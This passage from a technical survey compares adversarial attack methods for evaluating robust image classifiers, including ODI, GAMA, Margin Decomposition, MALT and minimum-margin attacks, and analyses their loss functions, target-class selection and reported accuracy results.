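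Tashiro and colleagues compared ODI with random starts using equal computation, with the margin loss and 20 restarts for both. Compared with random starts, ODI lowered accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, and from 43.5% to 42.3% on the ImageNet denoising network at 4/255. On the MNIST network the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. After some tuning, ODI lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network to 44.00% with 3,000 gradient steps per picture, while MultiTargeted had needed 180,000 to reach about the same accuracy.

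On six other CIFAR-10 defences, going from one random start to 20 lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points. Using ODI for the 20 starts lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17 points. Tashiro and colleagues also found that the first ODI run is sometimes weaker than an ordinary one because a random direction can lead to a poor starting point, so the method needs several restarts.

### A temporary push away from the clean output

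The Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA) changes the loss during the early steps of a single run. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, added a term that rewards any change in the network's output:

$$L = \max_{j \neq y} p_j(x') - p_y(x') + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left( p_i(x') - p_i(x) \right)^2$$

Here $x$ is the clean image and $x'$ the attacked one. The weight $\lambda$ falls steadily to zero during the run, and from then on the loss contains only the margin.

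GAMA computes its margin from softmax probabilities, although these had worked badly in Carlini and Wagner's smallest-perturbation attack. Sriramanan and colleagues tried both probabilities and logits on the TRADES network, and probabilities gave the stronger attack.

The gradient of the extra term weights each class by how far its probability has moved from its value on the clean picture. Suppose the clean probabilities are (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), with the true class first, and a few steps change them to (0.50, 0.26, 0.24). The second class still leads the third, so the margin alone would keep moving the attack towards the second. The second class has gained 0.01 and the third 0.09, so the extra term gives the third nine times as much weight. A run can therefore turn towards a class that started behind but whose probability rises faster under the attack. Sriramanan and colleagues compare the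 effect to momentum and show that the term smooths the loss surface of a network trained on single-step attacks.

On ten CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, one 100-step run of GAMA left accuracy 2.1 to 5.4 points lower than one 100-step run of ordinary PGD, and 0.9 to 3.1 points lower than one Auto-PGD run with DLR. It also came within 0.4 points of a 500-step multi-targeted attack on the top five wrong classes. When GAMA also used 500 steps, split across five restarts, the two attacks were within about 0.2 points of each other on every network.

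That is good evidence that GAMA gets most, but not all, of the benefit of targeting. Aiming GAMA at each of the five classes lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points more than five untargeted restarts did.

### Attacking the two halves of the margin separately

A run can also go the wrong way when there is only one wrong class to choose. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a two-class network with a single input value. Moving the input to the right lowers the true class's logit quickly and the wrong class's logit slowly. This raises the margin, so the attack keeps moving right until it reaches the edge of the budget without success. The adversarial example lies on the left, where the wrong class's logit rises and eventually overtakes the true one. Choosing a target can't help here, but raising the wrong class's logit on its own would move the attack left.

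To measure this imbalance in a real network, they looked at the pixel values where the gradients of the two terms, $\max_{i \neq y} z_i$ and $-z_y$, have opposite signs. At each of these the larger gradient decides the direction of the step. Let $r_1$ be the total size of the margin's gradient where the wrong-class term is larger, and $r_2$ the total where the true-class term is larger. The gradient imbalance ratio is

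$$\mathrm{GIR} = \max\left( \frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1} \right)$$

A ratio of 1 means the terms are balanced. The ratio was much higher for some defences than for a network with standard adversarial training.

The next experiment ran 20-step PGD with the same step size on the full margin and on each of its two terms alone. On the standard network, the full margin worked better than either term. On four defences (adversarial interpolation, feature scattering, bilateral training and Kim and Wang's method), raising the highest wrong-class logit alone worked better than the full margin.

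Their attack, Margin Decomposition, uses the two terms separately before combining them. In a run of 100 steps, the loss is

$$L = \begin{cases} \max_{i \neq y} z_i \;\text{ or }\; -z_y & \text{for about the first 20 steps} \\ \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y & \text{for the rest} \end{cases}$$

The first stage alternates between the two terms from one restart to the next. The step size starts at $2\epsilon$ in each stage and shrinks towards zero. A targeted version replaces the highest wrong-class logit with the logit of a chosen class.

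On 17 CIFAR-10 defences, untargeted Margin Decomposition lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 6.4 points more than the best of four other untargeted attacks. The difference was over 2 points on six of the defences. The table gives some of the results, with three targeted attacks for comparison. Each run took 100 steps, and the targeted attacks used 100 steps for each class.

| CIFAR-10 network | PGD | ODI | Margin Decomposition | MultiTargeted | Targeted DLR | Targeted Margin Decomposition |
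|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 50.85% | 45.07% | 66.30% | 37.53% | 37.54% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 44.89% | 42.16% | 43.37% | 37.29% | 36.72% |
| Bilateral training | 61.20% | 44.73% | 39.39% | 57.51% | 38.55% | 37.03% |
| Kim and Wang | 60.61% | 46.32% | 39.91% | 48.40% | 35.94% | 34.87% |
| Extra unlabelled data | 60.96% | 60.17% | 58.44% | 56.50% | 56.16% | 56.19% |
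| Early-stopped adversarial training | 55.80% | 54.50% | 52.94% | 52.42% | 52.35% | 52.31% |
| TRADES | 54.98% | 54.83% | 52.74% | 52.61% | 52.53% | 52.51% |

Differences in step size make these comparisons hard to interpret. PGD, ODI and MultiTargeted used a fixed step of 0.8/255, while Margin Decomposition started at 16/255. Ma and colleagues found that larger initial steps in the first stage made their attack clearly stronger. They also varied the length of that stage from 5 to 50 steps, but did not test the large steps without it, which would have isolated the effect of the separate terms.

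Ma and colleagues also tested SPSA, the gradient-estimating attack, on three of the four defences in the top rows of the table. This test gives cleaner evidence that changing the loss helps. Replacing SPSA's usual loss with the two-stage one raised its success rate by 11 to 17 percentage points with the same number of queries.

Ma and colleagues traced part of the problem to label smoothing, a training method that gives every wrong class a share of the probability in the training label. Adversarial interpolation, feature scattering and bilateral training all use it. Ma and colleagues trained the same architecture adversarially with and without smoothing. Smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but this apparent gain in robustness was almost certainly false, because accuracy under Margin Decomposition went from 44.70% to 44.54%.

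This experiment doesn't prove that unbalanced gradients caused the false gain. The imbalance ratio rose with smoothing, but smoothing also pushes the wrong classes towards equal probabilities, which could make it harder for an untargeted run to pick the best one to target. The ratio is also a poor guide to how much an ordinary attack misses. The MART defence had a higher ratio than Kim and Wang's, but Margin Decomposition beat the best other untargeted attack by only 1.4 points on MART, compared with 6.4 on Kim and Wang's network.

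### Which classes robust networks confuse

In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) attacked 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks with untargeted Auto-PGD and the DLR loss. Under attack, all 17 networks classified the same 3,319 of the 10,000 test images correctly and misclassified the same 2,471. Only some of the networks misclassified the remaining 4,210.

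The errors were concentrated in a few pairs of classes. On average, the networks mistook 243 of the 1,000 cats for dogs and 243 dogs for cats, but only one deer for a car. They also often confused planes with ships and deer with frogs, which tend to have similar backgrounds. For each true class, the two most common wrong answers together made up 58% of the errors, compared with the 22% expected if errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes.

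Schwinn and colleagues argued that this narrow choice of classes limits untargeted attacks. The count alone can't establish that, because it includes only the classes the attack reached, not those it could have reached. If no permitted change makes the classifier label a deer as a car, ignoring cars doesn't weaken the attack. Their stronger evidence is the earlier finding that targeted runs succeed on pictures where untargeted ones fail.

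They built a loss called Jitter to make the search more varied. It first rescales the logits so that the largest has a fixed size $\alpha$, and then measures how far the probabilities are from a perfect answer:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\left( \frac{\alpha z}{\max_i |z_i|} \right), \qquad L = \left\| \hat{p} + n - e_y \right\|_2$$

The vector $e_y$ has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and $n$ is random noise that changes at every step. Without the noise, the gradient would weight each wrong class by its probability, so the most probable ones would dominate. The noise changes these weights at random and sometimes gives more weight to a less probable class. Once the attack has succeeded, the loss also favours smaller changes to the picture.

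With Auto-PGD, Jitter produced lower accuracy than cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on all 19 networks tested. Its median lead over the next best loss was about half a point, but the lead reached 13.8 points on a defence by Jin and Rinard, whose network had logits all close to zero. Rescaling those logits lowered the network's accuracy under cross-entropy from 52.34% to 18.29%, and later adding the noise lowered it from 18.13% to 7.54%. The variety from the noise therefore helped on this network, though less than rescaling did. Because the network is so unusual, this result is weak evidence of how much the noise contributes to the half-point gain on typical ones.

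### Changing the loss partway through a run

Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, divided each attack run into equal stages and used a different familiar loss in each. The three-stage version uses cross-entropy, then the logit margin, then DLR, and each stage starts where the previous one stopped. They tested it on 25 networks from RobustBench with 100 steps, a fixed step size of $\epsilon/4$ and no restarts.

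The table shows five of these networks under their RobustBench names. The first three are CIFAR-10 models.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Cross-entropy, then margin | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang2019You | 46.28% | 47.44% | 47.97% | 45.33% | 45.32% |
| Zhang2020Geometry | 66.67% | 60.40% | 60.59% | 59.78% | 59.69% |
| Addepalli2021Towards_RN18 | 56.00% | 51.88% | 51.97% | 51.45% | 51.41% |
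| Hendrycks2019Using (CIFAR-100) | 33.17% | 30.84% | 32.34% | 29.43% | 29.36% |
| Engstrom2019Robustness (ImageNet) | 32.64% | 32.64% | 33.16% | 30.00% | 29.96% |

No loss was reliable on every model. The margin loss was the best of the three on 22 of the 25 networks and tied with cross-entropy on another, but cross-entropy beat it by 1.16 points on Zhang2019You. An evaluator who chose cross-entropy because of that result would have overestimated the accuracy of Zhang2020Geometry by more than six points.

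Compared with the better of the two losses alone, following cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average, and following it with DLR lowered accuracy by a further 1.39 points. The second gain is larger mainly because DLR alone was a weaker baseline. The two combinations ended only about 0.03 points apart. On the four ImageNet networks, the average gains were larger, at 2.08 points with the margin loss and 2.29 with DLR.

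Switching from the margin loss to DLR barely helped, presumably because the two losses are so similar. On CIFAR-10, starting with cross-entropy and finishing with the margin loss was better than the reverse order by 0.2 to 0.9 points. Cross-entropy responds to several wrong classes at once, so it may suit the early search better, before the margin loss concentrates the attack on one class.

Antoniou and colleagues also compared their three-stage attack with GAMA and Margin Decomposition, using the same step-size schedule as each rival. In single runs on the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, their attack was stronger than GAMA on 11 and equal on two. It was stronger than Margin Decomposition on 13, by an average of 0.15 points. GAMA was 1.1 points behind on one network, and all the other differences were below half a point.

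### Which explanation fits which network

These papers give different explanations for why a run settles on the wrong class: starting points that are too alike, unbalanced gradient terms, and too little variety in the search. Several of the experiments help show which fault is responsible, and this seems to depend on how the network was trained.

On ordinary adversarially trained networks, most failed attacks fail because they head for the wrong class. Ma and colleagues tested 11 networks that they did not consider prone to unbalanced gradients. On all of them, MultiTargeted came within about 0.3 points of targeted Margin Decomposition, although it used small fixed steps and never separated the two terms of the margin loss. Balancing the gradient therefore adds little once an attack tries every class. Untargeted methods don't always do as well as the targeted ones. On the network trained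 with extra unlabelled data, untargeted Margin Decomposition recovered only about half of the difference between PGD and the targeted attacks.

On the adversarial interpolation network, MultiTargeted tried all nine wrong classes and still left accuracy at 66.30%, while targeted DLR and targeted Margin Decomposition both reduced it to about 37.5%. Choosing the right class is therefore not enough on this network. Unbalanced gradients can't be the whole explanation either, since DLR never attacks the two terms separately. Both of the stronger attacks start with steps of $2\epsilon$, which may explain the difference. However, Margin Decomposition beat targeted DLR by 1.5 points on bilateral training and 1.1 points on Kim and Wang's network, so its first stage may have helped there.

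Starting points matter on these difficult networks, but ordinary restarts don't provide useful ones. Ma and colleagues ran PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps each on the adversarial interpolation network, and accuracy fell only from 72.48% to 70.70%. ODI achieved between 69% and 90% of Margin Decomposition's improvement over PGD on the four difficult networks in the table, although after its first two steps it takes the same small steps as PGD. This supports Tashiro and colleagues' explanation but doesn't rule out Ma and colleagues', because ODI's random weights also change the balance between the two terms during those first two steps.

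Antoniou and colleagues challenged the explanations for both Margin Decomposition and GAMA. Their own three losses each contain several logits, so they could suffer from unbalanced gradients, yet switching between them worked at least as well as Margin Decomposition. They suggested that switching losses might itself explain the success. GAMA also changes its loss during the run. In its code, the extra term starts with 50 times the weight of the margin and disappears after a quarter of the steps. But their study's 25 networks included none of the six that Ma and colleagues had identified as prone to unbalanced gradients, so the challenge applies only to networks less prone to the problem.

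On those networks, they tested whether switching losses within one run helps because it tries two losses or because it gives the second stage a better starting point. They ran 50 steps of cross-entropy and 50 steps of the margin loss separately, both from the clean image, and counted the attack as successful if either run succeeded. This gave about three quarters of the average gain from switching losses within one run, so most of the benefit came from trying two different losses. Starting the second stage where the first had ended added only about 0.3 points.

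### Use in later evaluations

AutoAttack contains none of these five methods. Ma and colleagues replaced two of its four attacks with their own, but this changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 points on 12 of 17 networks, and the largest improvement was 0.4 points.

Other attacks reuse some of these ideas. Adaptive AutoAttack, a faster ensemble from 2022, builds on ODI but bases its starting directions on earlier successes instead of picking them at random. A later attack on the margin between probabilities uses Margin Decomposition's two-stage schedule.

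Plain cross-entropy PGD is also still used, at least for studying how attacks behave. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) analyses loss curves from 20-step runs without restarts. Two of its networks reached similar average losses (0.388 and 0.440) but had substantially different robust accuracies at a larger budget.

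## 2022 to 2026: ranking the wrong classes by distance to the boundary

An evaluator who can make only nine targeted runs per picture has to choose nine target classes. AutoAttack uses the wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean picture. A class's logit shows how far it is behind the true class, but not how quickly an attacker can close the gap. Several attacks therefore estimate the distance from the picture to each class's decision boundary.

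### The distance in a linear classifier

Suppose that every logit is a linear function of the picture. The boundary for a wrong class $t$ is the set of pictures on which $z_t = z_y$, and the distance to it is

$$d_t = \frac{z_y - z_t}{\left\| \nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_y \right\|}$$

The numerator is the gap the attacker has to close, and the denominator is how fast that gap closes when the attacker moves in the best direction. If one wrong class has a logit 1 below the true class's and the norm is 10, its boundary is 0.1 away. If another wrong class has a logit 2 below but the norm is 40, its boundary is only 0.05 away. Ranking by logits puts the first class ahead even though the second is nearer.

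In the harder toy example from 2019, the formula gives a distance of 2 to class 1's boundary, which is outside the budget of 1. It gives a distance of 0.95 to class 2's boundary, which is within the budget, even though class 2 has a lower logit than class 1.

The norm in the denominator depends on how the budget measures changes. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the best direction is the gradient itself, and the denominator is the gradient's $\ell_2$ norm. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the best move is a signed step of size $\epsilon$. This step changes the logit difference by $\epsilon$ times the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries), so the denominator is the $\ell_1$ norm.

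Ignoring the limits on valid pixel values, class $t$ can overtake the true class in a linear classifier exactly when $d_t$ is less than $\epsilon$, so no attack is needed to check this. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the formula gives only an estimate, but it may still be accurate enough to rank the classes.

### DeepFool and FAB

The formula is older than most of the attacks in this history. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) used it to look for the smallest change that alters a network's answer. At each step, the attack computes the gradient of every logit, finds the class with the nearest boundary, and moves the image to where that boundary would be if the network were linear. It repeats this from the new position until the answer changes. The main version uses the $\ell_2$ norm, but the paper also gives an $\ell_\infty$ version, with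 the $\ell_1$ norm in the denominator.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced FAB, which later became part of AutoAttack. Like DeepFool, FAB picks the nearest class at every step. DeepFool stops at the first misclassified picture it finds, however far that is from the original. FAB biases each step towards the original, and after each success it moves a tenth of the way back and continues from there. On a set of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, averaged over several $\ell_\infty$ budgets, DeepFool left accuracy at 58.81% and FAB with ten restarts left it at 46.18%. Since both attacks choose classes in the same way, the difference must come mainly from the rest of the search.

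Like the DLR loss, the distances don't depend on the scale of the logits. Badly scaled logits kept one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at 90.2% under cross-entropy PGD, but FAB reduced it to 0.3%.

Finding the nearest class at every step takes a lot of memory on ImageNet, where the logit gradients for a single image take up about 600 megabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. The targeted version of FAB in AutoAttack avoids this by targeting the most likely wrong classes one at a time, keeping the same target for a whole run.

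Croce and Hein report that this lower-compute version almost always produced lower accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, although the original was usually stronger on MNIST. This is some evidence against always heading for the nearest boundary, probably because the estimate of which boundary is nearest is local. If the same class looks nearest from most starting points, restarts keep returning to it, whereas a fixed list makes the attack try other classes.

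### The minimum-margin attack

An attack can also rank the classes once, before it starts. In *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) ranked the wrong classes by the network's probabilities on the clean picture rather than by distance. This gives the same order as ranking by logits. Their attack targets the top three, five or nine classes in order and stops at the first success. Each run maximises the plain difference $z_t - z_y$, as in MultiTargeted, with a step-size rule from Auto-PGD.

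The table gives their results on two adversarially trained networks with a small architecture, ResNet-18. They compared the attack with an older form of AutoAttack, which runs DLR and FAB untargeted, and with a form that runs targeted versions of both.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Time | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, untargeted DLR and FAB | 46.43% | 3,885 s | 23.07% | 2,187 s |
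| AutoAttack, targeted DLR and FAB | 46.12% | 5,970 s | 22.53% | 2,967 s |
| Minimum-margin, 3 classes, 20 steps each | 46.69% | 126 s | 22.98% | 91 s |
| Minimum-margin, 5 classes, 20 steps each | 46.34% | 182 s | 22.72% | 137 s |
| Minimum-margin, 9 classes, 100 steps each | 46.11% | 1,421 s | 22.53% | 746 s |

Gao and colleagues claim that their attack performs comparably to AutoAttack in 3% of the time. This claim applies to the three-class version, compared with the older AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The three-class version left accuracy about half a point higher than targeted AutoAttack did on both datasets, and 1.8 points higher on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The nine-class version matched targeted AutoAttack or did very slightly better, in about a quarter of the time.

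On CIFAR-100, attacking the five most likely wrong classes found about 99.8% as many adversarial examples as attacking all 99, in 5% of the time. Since the attack succeeded on roughly 77% of the pictures, leaving out the other 94 classes raised measured accuracy by about 0.14 points. This result comes from one small network, but it suggests that AutoAttack's limit of nine classes rarely matters on CIFAR-100.

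The order of the classes matters more when the list is short. Gao and colleagues also tried ranking the classes by their probabilities on an image they had already attacked. On CIFAR-10, with a simpler fixed step size, three targets left accuracy at 48.23% with the clean ranking and 47.92% with a ranking made after 20 PGD steps, compared with 47.81% for all nine targets. They judged the improvement too small to justify the extra computation, though it was about three quarters of the most that a better choice of three classes could have gained. On CIFAR-100, ranking after a single FGSM step closed about 70% of the gap between three targets and nine. The attacked image gives information about which classes rise quickly that is missing from the clean logits.

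They also compared losses in targeted runs, whereas Croce and Hein had compared them only in untargeted runs. With 20-step PGD and nine targets on the CIFAR-10 network, the plain logit difference succeeded on 5,219 of 10,000 pictures and targeted DLR on 5,078. The plain difference alone succeeded on 143 pictures, and DLR alone on 2. One possible cause is that targeted DLR can reward raising the true-class logit when the target is a low-ranked class. The test covers one network and short runs, so it doesn't establish that the plain difference is better in general.

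### MALT

In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) ranked the classes by estimated distance to the boundary instead of by probability. They called their attack MALT, short for mesoscopic almost linearity targeting.

1. Take the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean picture.
2. For each of them, compute the gradient of its logit and use the distance formula to estimate how far away its boundary is.
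3. Keep the nine classes with the nearest boundaries.
4. Run Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss for 100 steps towards each of the nine in turn, and stop at the first misclassification.

MALT calculates the distances once, from the clean image, and then runs a full attack on each target. DeepFool and the original FAB recalculate the distances at every step.

The paper's formulas need care with the sign. The printed score is

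$$s_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{\left\| \nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_y \right\|}$$

On a correctly classified image the numerator is never positive, so the nearest boundary has the largest score, the one closest to zero. The paper's lemma on linear classifiers instead picks the class with the smallest score. In the example at the start of this section, the scores are $-0.1$ and $-0.05$, so the lemma picks the class with $-0.1$, whose boundary is farther away. The lemma needs an absolute value around the numerator, as in DeepFool. The algorithm sorts the classes by score and takes the top of the list, which is correct if the largest scores come first.

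Melamed and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes for a picture on which every attack fails.

| Component | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MALT: scoring 100 classes | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| MALT: nine targeted runs | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| AutoAttack: untargeted cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| AutoAttack: targeted DLR | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| AutoAttack: targeted FAB | 1,827 | 900 | 2,727 |
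| AutoAttack: Square Attack | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

MALT needs 1,900 passes in total and AutoAttack 9,727. MALT's nine runs take as many passes as AutoAttack's own targeted DLR runs, and the ranking adds another 100, so all of the saving comes from leaving out AutoAttack's other three attacks. The minimum-margin attack had achieved a similar saving two years earlier with an ordinary ranking by probability. The distance ranking is worthwhile only if it lets nine targeted runs find everything the full ensemble finds, or more.

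### Are trained networks linear enough?

A ranking made on the clean picture is useful only if it still roughly holds near the adversarial example. Most networks are piecewise linear, so they are exactly linear over tiny distances but far from linear over large ones. Melamed and colleagues argue that they are almost linear over the intermediate distances between a picture and its nearest adversarial examples.

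Their theorem concerns a two-layer network with a single output, trained on pictures that all lie in a flat subspace $P$ of dimension $\ell$ within the $d$-dimensional space of possible pictures. Ordinary training on such pictures moves the first-layer weights only within $P$. At right angles to $P$ the weights keep their random initial values, and random networks are known to be almost linear. For a change $v$ at right angles to $P$ with length at most $R$, the theorem bounds how much the gradient can vary:

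$$\left\| \Pi \left( \nabla N(x) - \nabla N(x+v) \right) \right\| \le 20LR \left( \sqrt{\frac{\log (m/\delta)}{d - \ell}} + \frac{\log (1/\delta)}{m} \right)$$

$N$ is the network's output, $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the gradient perpendicular to $P$, $L$ measures how sharply the activation function bends, and $m$ is the number of hidden neurons. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. A companion theorem shows that the gradient doesn't shrink towards zero if the slope of the activation function stays above some positive constant. Together, the two results imply that the relative change in the gradient becomes negligible in high dimensions, as long as $R$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{d-\ell}$.

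This setting is very different from attacks on robust classifiers. A network with one output has only one boundary, so there are no classes to rank. Adversarial training uses altered images that generally leave the subspace, so it changes the weights that the proof requires to stay random. The limit on $R$ is also a problem, because a change that uses the full $\ell_\infty$ budget on every pixel value has an $\ell_2$ length of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, which grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ for a fixed $\epsilon$.

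The measurements on trained robust networks are more relevant. Using a Swin-L network for ImageNet and a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-100, Melamed and colleagues moved each test picture to the edge of the budget in 100 small steps and recorded how much the gradient had changed relative to its original length. The gradient hardly changed when they moved in random directions. When they moved along the gradient, as an attack would, each step changed it slightly, but the changes accumulated.

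Their theory predicts that the relative change should shrink, or at least not grow, as pictures get larger. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-100 picture, and the average change was nearly the same on the two networks. But the networks also differed in architecture, training and budget, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

Melamed and colleagues also plotted the logits of a few pictures along the path to an adversarial example. The logits stayed close to the straight lines predicted from the clean gradients, except on a picture where AutoAttack had failed, where they were noticeably less linear. They suspect that this is typical of pictures that are hard to attack. If so, the distance estimates are least reliable on these hard pictures, where the choice of target matters most.

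### How many more pictures MALT breaks

Melamed and colleagues tested MALT on nine robust networks, with perturbation limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The test sets contain 10,000 and 5,000 images, so the small differences in accuracy can be converted to whole numbers of images.

| Network | AutoAttack | MALT | Extra pictures | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 (Wang) | 42.67% | 42.66% | 1 | 3.87 times |
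| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 (Cui) | 39.18% | 39.18% | 0 | 3.43 times |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 (Wang) | 38.83% | 38.79% | 4 | 3.36 times |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal) | 36.88% | 36.81% | 7 | 3.42 times |
| ImageNet, Swin-L (Liu) | 59.90% | 59.84% | 3 | 5.18 times |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L (Liu) | 58.88% | 58.82% | 3 | 5.22 times |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L (Singh) | 57.96% | 57.94% | 1 | 4.86 times |
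| ImageNet, Swin-B (Liu) | 56.56% | 56.54% | 1 | 5.02 times |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B (Singh) | 56.52% | 56.48% | 2 | 5.00 times |

Across all nine networks, MALT succeeded on 22 more pictures than AutoAttack in 65,000 tests. On Swin-L, it succeeded on three of the 2,995 pictures on which AutoAttack had failed. The ranking of the networks was the same under both attacks. Melamed and colleagues report that MALT also succeeded on every picture on which AutoAttack did.

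The CIFAR-100 comparison slightly favours MALT. Auto-PGD's results vary randomly between runs, and Melamed and colleagues used the best of five MALT runs for each network but took the AutoAttack figures from the RobustBench website. However, they counted an image as an extra success for MALT only if the successful target was outside AutoAttack's nine, so the improvement is not just luck with the same targets. On ImageNet, they ran both attacks themselves.

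The main practical gain is a speedup of about 3.5 times on CIFAR-100 and 5 times on ImageNet. The speedup is smaller on CIFAR-100 because the networks are less robust, so AutoAttack's early attacks remove more of the images before the slow later ones begin, leaving less time to save.

The extra images confirm that the nine most likely classes are not always the right ones to target. On two ImageNet images, both an attack targeting the most likely wrong class and the full AutoAttack failed, while MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits. The problem in the toy example therefore also occurs on real images, but rarely.

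When Melamed and colleagues scored all of ImageNet's classes on Swin-L instead of only the top 100, accuracy stayed at 59.84%, though each image needed about 900 more backward passes. This doesn't rule out that an attack could reach a class outside the top 100, since MALT still attacked only nine classes, but ranking by estimated distance didn't find one.

The search method mattered more than the choice of classes. On Swin-L, replacing Auto-PGD with targeted FAB while keeping MALT's ranking left accuracy at 60.64%, which means 40 more images survived the attack. By comparison, MALT with Auto-PGD fooled the classifier on three more images than AutoAttack did.

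### The wrong norm for the budget

MALT's ranking comes from an analysis of $\ell_2$ distance, but all of its main tests use an $\ell_\infty$ budget, for which the exact denominator is the $\ell_1$ norm. The two norms can disagree about which class is nearer. Take a picture with four pixel values and two wrong classes, A and B, each 1.2 behind the true class:

| Class | Gradient of $z_t - z_y$ | $\ell_2$ norm | $\ell_1$ norm | $\ell_2$ distance | $\ell_\infty$ distance |
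|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

MALT would rank A first, but an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.25 can reach only B, by changing all four values at once. Using the $\ell_2$ norm ranks classes too low when their gradient is spread over many pixels, and an $\ell_\infty$ attack can exploit that spread.

Whether this matters in practice depends on how much the spread varies from class to class. If the gradients for different classes are about equally spread out, one norm is roughly a constant multiple of the other and the order hardly changes. Melamed and colleagues don't report a comparison. It would take little extra computation because both norms come from the same 100 gradients, and DeepFool had given the $\ell_\infty$ formula nine years earlier. The gain would probably be small, since the ranking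 affects so few pictures.

### Classes that attract errors

Some classes may be good targets for almost any picture. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, looked for them in adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of several architectures. For each class they computed a class false positive score, the share of all the network's errors in which it wrongly answers with that class:

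$$\mathrm{CFPS}(j) = \frac{\text{number of errors in which the network answers } j}{\text{total number of errors}}$$

If errors were spread evenly, each of the ten classes would score 0.1. On clean pictures, "cat" and "airplane" scored highest. The networks were least accurate on pictures of birds, deer and dogs, but they mistook relatively few other pictures for those animals. So a class that the network recognises poorly isn't necessarily one that other pictures are easily mistaken for.

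The same split appeared under attack. After 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, the networks were least accurate on deer, while their most common wrong prediction was "cat". These counts have the same weakness as those of Schwinn and colleagues, because an untargeted attack partly determines which wrong class is predicted. Medi and colleagues therefore also ran targeted PGD on one ResNet-50, and "cat" was an easier target than "deer" there too. That test used a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual size.

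Medi and colleagues suggest that cats look so varied in the training pictures that the network forms a complicated region for the class, with a boundary close to almost every other class. They didn't measure those distances. Even if they are right, this helps little on CIFAR-10, where an attacker can try all nine wrong classes and would only save time by starting with "cat". It could help more in choosing targets on ImageNet, but they only assume that similar biases exist on other datasets.

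### Fixing the target in query-based attacks

Attackers who can't compute gradients send altered pictures to the network and see only its output scores, so an attack that keeps changing direction wastes queries. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, proposed running such an attack untargeted for a few steps, then targeting whichever wrong class has the highest score for the rest of the run. Any misclassification still counts as a success.

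They tested this with three attacks on five standard ImageNet classifiers, none of them adversarially trained. SimBA makes small changes and keeps those that lower the true class's probability. Square Attack tries random square patches, and they ran it with cross-entropy instead of its usual margin loss. On ResNet-50, fixing the target raised SimBA's success rate from 43% to 70% and Square Attack's from 81% to 94%. Bandits, which estimates gradients from its queries, did not improve.

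The gain disappears when the attack uses a margin loss. The next table shows results for Square Attack on ResNet-50 with a higher limit of 15,000 queries.

| Loss and target | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, untargeted | 85.0% |
| Cross-entropy, target fixed early | 98.0% |
| Cross-entropy, target known from an earlier run | 99.0% |
| Margin, untargeted | 98.7% |
| Margin, target fixed early | 98.7% |

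The margin loss already raises the leading wrong class at every step, so fixing that class in advance adds nothing. However, fixing a target requires ranking the classes only once, while the margin loss needs the logits throughout the attack.

The target class has to be plausible. With a random target, SimBA's success rate fell to 14% and Square Attack's to 53%, well below their untargeted rates. Targeting the most likely wrong class on the clean image, without any untargeted steps, worked almost as well as the full method. On standard classifiers, an attack can reach many wrong classes, so committing to any plausible one is usually enough. The method doesn't search for a class that starts with a lower score but has a closer boundary. Its results therefore don't show that a margin loss makes multi-targeted attacks unnecessary on robust networks, where the attack may be unable to reach the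 leading wrong class.

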